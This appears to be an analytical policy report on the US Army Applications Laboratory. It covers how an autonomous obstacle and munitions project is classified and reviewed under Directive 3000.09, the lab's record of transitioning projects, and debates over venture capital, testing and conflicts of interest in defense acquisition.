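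Armies use obstacles, including mines, to slow an enemy or steer it to where they can attack it. The US Army's existing systems are old and take a lot of work to use. In its 2025 report, the Army Applications Laboratory described a project to create obstacles 70 to 150 km beyond the front line using uncrewed aircraft or ground vehicles. The Army has contributed $3.4 million and the Marine Corps $1.9 million. Some of the proposed systems would use lethal munitions that can distinguish between types of target.

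According to a summary by Sweetspot, a site that tracks government contracts, the call for proposals allowed uncrewed systems that form obstacles, explosive loitering munitions, or devices that activate when they identify a threat. The Army was also interested in connecting remote sensors to weapons "at machine speed with human-in-the-loop". The project was still in development in early 2025, and its legal category depends on the design the Army chooses.

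Suppose the Army scatters munitions along a road 100 km behind the front to attack an enemy supply column, and they explode when a vehicle comes near. These munitions are mines. Amended Protocol II to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, the main mine treaty the United States has joined, defines mines in much this way. Directive 3000.09 excludes mines, so this design would not need a senior review.

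If sensors detect the column and a soldier selects it before the munitions attack, the system is semi-autonomous. The directive's rules on testing, controls and legal review apply, but the senior review does not. The words "human-in-the-loop" suggest the Army intended something like this.

If the munitions wait, recognize a tank and attack it without a person selecting it, the system is autonomous and needs both senior approvals. The exemptions would not apply, because they cover non-lethal weapons and the defense of bases and vehicles. These munitions would be lethal and at least 70 km beyond the front.

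A munition that attacks any tank but not trucks selects its own targets, since a type of target is not a specific group. But if it lies on the ground until a passing tank sets it off, it also fits the treaty's definition of a mine. The directive does not define mines or explain how to treat a weapon that fits both descriptions. Oddly, a munition that can tell targets apart might therefore need the senior review, while a crude one that blows up any passing vehicle would avoid it.

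The radio link may matter even more, because soldiers 100 km away need it to select targets and the enemy will try to jam it. If the munitions shut down when the link fails, the system can remain semi-autonomous. If they switch to attacking on their own, the system has an autonomous mode and needs the senior review, even if soldiers normally select the targets.

Other restrictions would apply to a mine design. The call for proposals noted limits on using the Army's existing systems outside the Korean peninsula. President Trump lifted a limit on antipersonnel mines in 2020. President Biden restricted their use to Korea in 2022, but Trump may have lifted that restriction since. Biden's policy did not cover mines designed to destroy vehicles. The treaty covers both kinds, and requires that anti-vehicle mines dropped by aircraft destroy or disable themselves after a time, as far as feasible.

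The Army has continued to pursue the idea. Minadeo (2025) reported in *Army wants to incorporate autonomy into terrain-shaping missions* that in August 2025 the Army, in partnership with the United Kingdom, asked companies about systems that could place and recover obstacles autonomously, with production planned by 2030. The request was for brigades and may not have grown out of AAL's project. Because a single controller would operate the obstacles, good target information and a dependable way to call off an attack are even more important.

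### Does the review come too late?

The first senior review comes before formal development. In a major program, formal development starts at Milestone B, when the Pentagon decides to begin engineering the actual product. In smaller programs, it starts after a preliminary design review. AAL usually works at an earlier stage. Its SBIR awards pay for concepts and prototypes, and its regular research money comes from a budget category two steps before system development. AAL can therefore fund a prototype of an autonomous weapon before anyone has to submit it for senior review.

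That may be early enough, because officials need a design to assess and a prototype can give them test results. The Army has not yet committed to buying the weapon, and the directive's requirements for human judgment and testing already apply. Army representatives can also ask the Autonomous Weapon Systems Working Group, which includes lawyers and testing officials, whether a project will need approval. If the weapon goes ahead, the review before fielding provides another check.

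But by the end of Phase II a company may have chosen its sensors, trained its target-recognition software and decided what happens when the radio link fails. These choices determine how much control a soldier has, and a small firm may not have the money to reverse them. These firms can also influence requirements documents, so a prototype's level of autonomy could become part of the Army's official requirements before the senior officials have considered it.

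For Deep Terrain Shaping Obstacles, the Army still has time to deal with this, and AAL could arrange a consultation with the working group while the companies compare designs. Ready-made weapons are a bigger concern because, if a company has already developed a weapon with its own money, the fielding review may be the only one left. By the time of that review, a unit may have trained with the weapon for a year and be reluctant to give it up.

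AAL says nothing about reviews, but that is only weak evidence that none has taken place. Most of its projects do not need one, and the Pentagon says little about the process. Human Rights Watch (2023) cited a 2019 report in which the Congressional Research Service said it knew of no weapon that had gone through senior review. When campaigners asked about this in January 2023, a Pentagon official would not comment on individual weapons.

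### Letting soldiers use imperfect machines

In its 2025 report, AAL argued that soldiers need practice with fully autonomous systems while the systems are still imperfect. Before soldiers can operate a prototype, the Army's test command must issue a safety release, a document that describes the known hazards and sets limits on use. AAL has not reported the results of its work with the command on these releases.

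The directive leaves room for this kind of practice. It does not treat experiments as fielding, and it requires training that teaches operators the limits of a weapon's autonomy. CSIS also recommends experimenting with autonomy in exercises now, provided that the military examines how the systems behave and where they fail.

Perley also wanted AAL to take more technical risk, writing in the same report that its projects were probably not risky enough because about half of those it completed had found a user or gone on to further development. This is a reasonable argument about research spending, since a failed prototype costs perhaps a million dollars or two, but it does not justify taking more risk with people's safety.

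The case for early practice is strongest for unarmed machines. If a robotic truck gets stuck in a ditch during an exercise, the unit can learn a lot with little harm or expense. With an armed machine, the Army also needs to know whether it will attack the right target, but a safety release deals mainly with hazards to the soldiers using the machine.

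## Does venture-style acceleration serve the Army well, and at what risk?

Venture-style acceleration gives the Army a fairly cheap way to try commercial technology. By the end of 2024, about half of AAL's completed projects had moved to another organization, but more often to a laboratory than to a buyer or to soldiers. The approach is riskier for weapons, because investors want fast growth and careful testing takes time. Most published criticism is about venture capital in defense generally, and very little mentions AAL.

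### The case for speed

AAL's supporters point out that companies now pay for most American research, while the Army's budget is slow to catch up. Companies' share may have grown because they spent more, not because government research shrank. Either way, the Army now has to look for much of its technology in products it did not pay to develop.

The delay hurts small companies most. Perley's *How Can We Measure if Defense Innovation Works?* (2025) argues that few can wait a year or two between a deal and the first payment, and that their investors want good returns within five to seven years. AAL recommends paying for a piece of work worth up to $100,000 at the end of the first week. It also advises keeping the same soldiers on a project throughout, so that a company does not get contradictory advice at each trial. AAL does not control the security approval that software needs before it can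 run on military networks, which often costs over $1 million and can take a year, according to its *Performance Report 2025* (2025). Many of AAL's prototype awards are not much bigger than this cost.

Taqtile's repair guide is a good example of the approach working. In 2019 a soldier at Fort Cavazos complained about vehicle maintenance paperwork and suggested the augmented-reality guidance that car mechanics already used. Taqtile received about $110,000 for a concept and $1.6 million for a prototype. It also brought in $250,000 of private money, which SBIR matched with $500,000. By early 2025 soldiers in Europe and the Indo-Pacific were using the software, and individual units could buy licenses.

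The Army now makes the same case on a much larger scale. Manning (2026), its senior science and technology official, told senators in *Reviewing Department of War Science and Technology Strategy, Policy, and Programs* that speed matters more than perfection and that the war in Ukraine had cut product development to weeks or days. He said FUZE works with "a venture-capitalist mindset," dealing with more than 1,000 companies a year, putting more money into the promising ones and dropping the others before the Army has spent billions.

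Manning's main example was Merops, a truck-mounted system that launches small drones to intercept other drones. After drones entered Polish and Romanian airspace in late 2025, an Army team went to the region within days, watched Merops work and used an existing contract to obtain 50 systems. The Army now plans to buy Merops through its ordinary programs. But Merops had already worked in combat in Ukraine, which made moving quickly much easier to justify than it would be for a startup's prototype.

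### Where AAL's projects ended up

AAL had completed 31 projects by the end of 2024, and it counted 16 of them, or 52%, as transitions. A year earlier it had counted nine out of 20, so seven of the 11 projects that finished in 2024 must have transitioned. With so few projects, one good year can change the overall rate a lot.

The 16 successful projects produced 23 technologies, because some projects had more than one. AAL gives their destinations as percentages of 23, but the percentages only produce whole numbers if the total is 22:

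| Destination | Share | Technologies |
|---|---|---|
| Laboratories, for more research | 31.8% | 7 |
| Laboratories, for integration into a larger system | 22.7% | 5 |
| Program offices | 22.7% | 5 |
| Directly to soldiers | 9.1% | 2 |
| Another armed service | 4.5% | 1 |
| Industry, as subcontractors | 4.5% | 1 |

These add up to 21, so one or two technologies are missing.

More than half went to other laboratories. Perley told Defense One that AAL finishes with a project in two or three years, so a laboratory may be the right place for a good idea that needs longer. But such a transfer leaves open whether anyone will eventually buy the product. AAL's three motor-generators for drones went to the Army Research Laboratory for about one more year of testing, and AAL was paying for further work on one of them.

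Seven technologies went to program offices or straight to soldiers. They came from at most seven of the 31 projects, or 23%. A program office can also lose its program, as the Robotic Combat Vehicle office did in 2025.

The cost was reasonable. AAL spent $68.5 million on its completed projects, or just under $10 million for each technology that reached a program office or soldiers, and partners added $38.6 million. AAL values follow-on contracts at $58.7 million, although the contracts it lists add up to $63.0 million. Hendrick Motorsports alone accounts for $24 million. By either total, later customers had committed less than AAL had spent. More contracts may follow, and the price of a contract is a poor measure of how useful the product is.

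Fifteen projects failed. In seven, the technology worked but the Army did not adopt it, and Apptronik's robotic arm seems to be one of these. Five projects failed technically, and in the other three the Army's needs changed. So two-thirds of the failures had more to do with the Army than with the technology, even though AAL tries to find a buyer before it advertises for companies.

Perley wanted AAL to take more technical risk because she suspected it was settling for products twice as good as existing ones when ten times might be possible. She expected the success rate to fall as projects became harder. The figures partly support her view, because the technology itself failed in only five of 31 projects.

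But harder projects would still need to find customers. A venture fund can afford many failures because one company may return 50 or 100 times the original investment. The Army gets a comparable benefit only if it buys a successful product in large numbers, and AAL's biggest follow-on contract was $24 million.

It is also unclear how much soldiers have gained. Perley told Defense One that AAL began its early projects without setting targets, such as how much farther from a minefield soldiers should be able to stand while clearing it. AAL now has a test of demand, named after the CONEX shipping containers in which units leave equipment they don't want. Soldiers rate from zero to ten how likely they would be to take a product out of the container and use it. They score the product as designed, in its current state and with their suggested changes. This is a sensible measure, but AAL's 2024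 and 2025 reports include no scores.

### Do venture-backed companies do better?

According to the Army Applications Laboratory, 10 of its 42 venture-backed companies (23.8%) had transitioned, compared with 13 of the other 130 (10%).

The gap is about 14 percentage points, but it is based on small numbers. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 2 to 29 points, so venture-backed companies could be barely ahead or far ahead. If just three of the ten had failed, the gap would have been less than 7 points.

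Even a precise figure would not show that venture backing causes success. Investors try to pick companies with strong teams and nearly finished products, and those companies might have done just as well with the Army without the funding. Investors could also be backing companies because the Army has already shown interest in them. AAL does not say whether the funding came before or after the transition.

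The groups may differ in other ways. Some of the 172 companies still had projects running and others had received money only for a concept, and neither kind had much chance to transition. If such companies made up a larger share of those without venture backing, that group's transition rate would look worse for reasons unrelated to investors.

AAL's most impressive figure is the $1.68 billion that its companies raised after receiving an AAL contract. That is almost $10 million per company, but the average is probably misleading because venture funding tends to go to a few companies, and a single very large deal could account for much of the total. AAL does not publish a breakdown.

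The total also includes money that the companies would have raised anyway. It grew by about $750 million in a year, from $933 million, while AAL's own awards grew by less than $20 million. Investors were putting a lot of money into defense at the time, and AAL cites more than $150 billion since 2021. AAL also said in its 2024 report that companies' private funding rose by an average of 45% after an AAL contract. But startups that survive normally raise larger amounts as they grow, with or without an Army contract.

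A contract may well help a company attract investors, since it shows the Army's interest and gives the company a chance to improve its product. AAL could estimate the size of this effect by comparing companies that narrowly won a contract with those that narrowly missed one. Its calls often draw dozens of applications for a handful of places, so it should have plenty of companies to compare.

### Do investors shape what the Army wants?

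In *From blitzkrieg to blitzscaling*, the political theorist Schwarz (2025) argues that venture capital influences military priorities as well as purchases. Schwarz starts with how venture funds make money. About 6% of deals produce 60% of the returns, so a fund needs a few of its companies to grow enormously within about ten years. A startup has to show growth every 12 to 18 months to raise its next round of funding. The Pentagon normally buys too slowly for that, so investors try to change it by lobbying, hiring former officials, suing the military over contracts and warning of a coming war with China.

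Schwarz sees investors' influence in Replicator, a Pentagon plan to acquire thousands of small autonomous drones within 18 to 24 months. In a later essay, *Tech, Venture Capital and the Hype of War*, Schwarz (2026) argues that startups have to exaggerate what their products can do to keep investors interested, and that investors come to depend on conflict for their returns. Responsible Statecraft similarly claims that investors' influence favors weapons that suit their business model rather than a military strategy.

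Schwarz makes a good case that investors have a motive and access to officials, but it is harder to show that they changed a particular decision. Replicator's deadline matches a startup's funding cycle, but fear of China or seeing cheap drones destroy tanks in Ukraine could have produced the same deadline.

Defenders of faster buying also point to the war in Ukraine. *Constraint Breeds Lethality*, an Army War College article, cites roughly 2,800 Russian strikes with the Lancet, an explosive drone that costs $30,000 to $35,000 and is often used against equipment worth millions. It argues that weapons become more lethal when their makers concentrate on speed, low cost and proof in battle. This is good evidence for cheap weapons that can be improved quickly, but not for venture capital in particular, because the Lancet's maker, ZALA, belongs to the Kalashnikov arms group.

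AAL's record up to 2025 does not fit Schwarz's account very well. Three-quarters of its companies had no venture backing, and many of its projects began with soldiers' complaints about problems that investors have little reason to invent, such as spare parts or ammunition accounting forms.

More recently, AAL has paid more attention to investors. Perley argued that innovation offices trying to attract small companies should measure whether investors earn enough to put more money into defense. In the 2025 report, she noted the growth of weapons startups with only military customers and wrote that the Pentagon and its partners needed to create returns for private capital. Her concern is practical, because these startups have no civilian sales to fall back on. But an office that judges itself partly by investors' returns may favor companies that are good at raising money over those with the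 most useful product.

### Does speed weaken testing?

The anthropologist Roberto González is more concerned about safety. According to a summary of his 2024 report by Intimacies of Remote Warfare, a research project at Utrecht, investors' demand for quick returns can lead startups to sell weapons without enough testing, which puts soldiers and civilians at risk. González (2026) returns to Silicon Valley's militarization in *Guerra algorítmica*.

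Some of the Pentagon's faster ways of buying also involve less oversight. Schwarz points to other transaction agreements, which bypass the normal federal purchasing rules and let the military sign contracts with startups more quickly, but give the government and taxpayers less protection than ordinary contracts do. The testing duties in Directive 3000.09 still apply, but the Pentagon's operational test office may soon have far less money for tests.

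Companies also struggle to test their products. AAL reports a shortage of commercial ranges, especially ones that can handle explosives or electronic warfare. A company may therefore have to show its product to the Army before testing it properly. AAL suggests a national database that would help companies find ranges and show where the country needs more of them.

Defenders reply that early trials with soldiers are a form of testing. If soldiers find a repair app confusing, the company can fix it the following week. Defenders also argue that the traditional approach has a poor record. The Army spent years on programs such as Future Combat Systems, which it canceled in 2009, and a new scout helicopter, which it canceled in 2024. A small prototype that fails after a year costs far less.

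Early trials are much less useful for finding rare but dangerous mistakes. To be 95% confident that a weapon picks the wrong target less than once in 1,000 engagements, the Army would need about 3,000 realistic trials without an error. Simulations can provide some of these, but only if they match real conditions. A few weeks of use by one unit would provide far too few, and soldiers' approval of the weapon would not make up for the missing trials.

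Ukraine buys weapons quickly and tests them in combat. Its brigades can buy directly from manufacturers, and soldiers can exchange points for weapons on an online market called Brave1. According to Schwarz, they earn 40 points for destroying a tank and about 12 for killing a Russian soldier. Units at the front soon find out if a drone does not work. American soldiers in peacetime cannot provide the same feedback, so a startup may be able to reach its next funding round with little more than good demonstrations.

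Even combat does not fully test a weapon. A scheme that rewards destroyed tanks encourages soldiers to choose weapons that hit tanks, but provides much less information about how often those weapons hit something else. The US Army would still need its own tests for that, but its leaders want to move faster. The Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, notes that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth has called the purchase of new weapons technology "unacceptably slow". The center also warns that AI could make soldiers less sensitive to killing by turning people into data points on a screen.

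### Conflicts of interest

People often move between defense jobs and jobs in technology or venture capital. Schwarz reports that more than 50 former Pentagon officials work for venture firms, where they can use their contacts to press for more spending on new technology. The Army has also sworn in four technology executives, from companies including Palantir, Meta and OpenAI, as senior reserve officers.

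Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, shows how hard it can be to separate expertise from financial interest. Schmidt was the first chairman of the Defense Innovation Board, which advises the Pentagon, and has also invested in military startups. In 2018 he said that the Pentagon had an "innovation adoption problem" rather than an innovation problem, a remark that War on the Rocks' *Innovation Adoption for All* (2024) called apt. Schmidt stood to gain from faster adoption, but AAL's figures suggest he was right. More of its projects failed because the Army did not adopt a working product than because the technology failed.

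Traditional defense contractors have hired former officials for decades, as Schwarz acknowledges, so startups did not invent the practice. The Army also needs advice from people who understand modern software, and many of them work for companies that sell it. These are good reasons to let people move between the Army and industry, but not to let them influence decisions they could profit from. The evidence here shows opportunities for a conflict of interest, but not that anyone corrupted a particular purchase.

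The most likely conflict of interest at AAL is over requirements documents, because the companies that help shape them may later compete to meet them. A company could suggest a target that only its own product meets, and AAL's 2025 report does not explain how the lab guards against this. Companies do know what is technically possible, however, and a cohort gives the Army several opinions to compare.

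### Prototypes without buyers

Innovation offices have a reputation for producing impressive demonstrations with no lasting results. A Hoover Institution chapter, written seven years after the Pentagon created the Defense Innovation Unit, credits such offices with "stunning successes" on a small scale. But it concludes that they had not meaningfully changed how the Pentagon adopts new technology or buys large systems.

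Perley accepts that the offices' work is not tied to acquisition programs, the usual route to soldiers, but replies that other routes exist. Her figures give this only limited support, since just two of AAL's technologies went directly to soldiers.

Manning believes the Army has now dealt with much of the problem. It has put its buying under a few portfolio executives, each with a center that brings together researchers, buyers and the people who write requirements. He told the Senate that this had "effectively eliminated" the barriers between these groups. The reform should help, but in May 2026 it was too new to have much of a record.

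The closest thing to outside criticism of AAL itself is a fairly friendly 2024 article in Breaking Defense, which reported that more than half of AAL's finished projects had ended for lack of long-term funding. The article still called AAL's success rate, then 45%, arguably a pass, because a venture investor would be pleased if nearly half of its companies survived. That comparison is generous, because AAL counts a transfer to another laboratory as a success. The article also overstates the role of funding, since AAL's later figures show that some projects failed technically or no longer met a need.

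Palmer Luckey, the founder of Anduril, has said the United States could spend perhaps half as much on defense and be better protected if it stopped buying the "wrong things". The Nation (2026) doubts that the new technology companies can deliver better weapons for less. AAL has little evidence either way. It says the two small companies behind its parts-ordering software did work that large contractors usually do at a much higher cost, but it gives no price for comparison.

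AAL's newer DevX catalog could shorten the wait for a contract, but a buyer still needs money in its budget.
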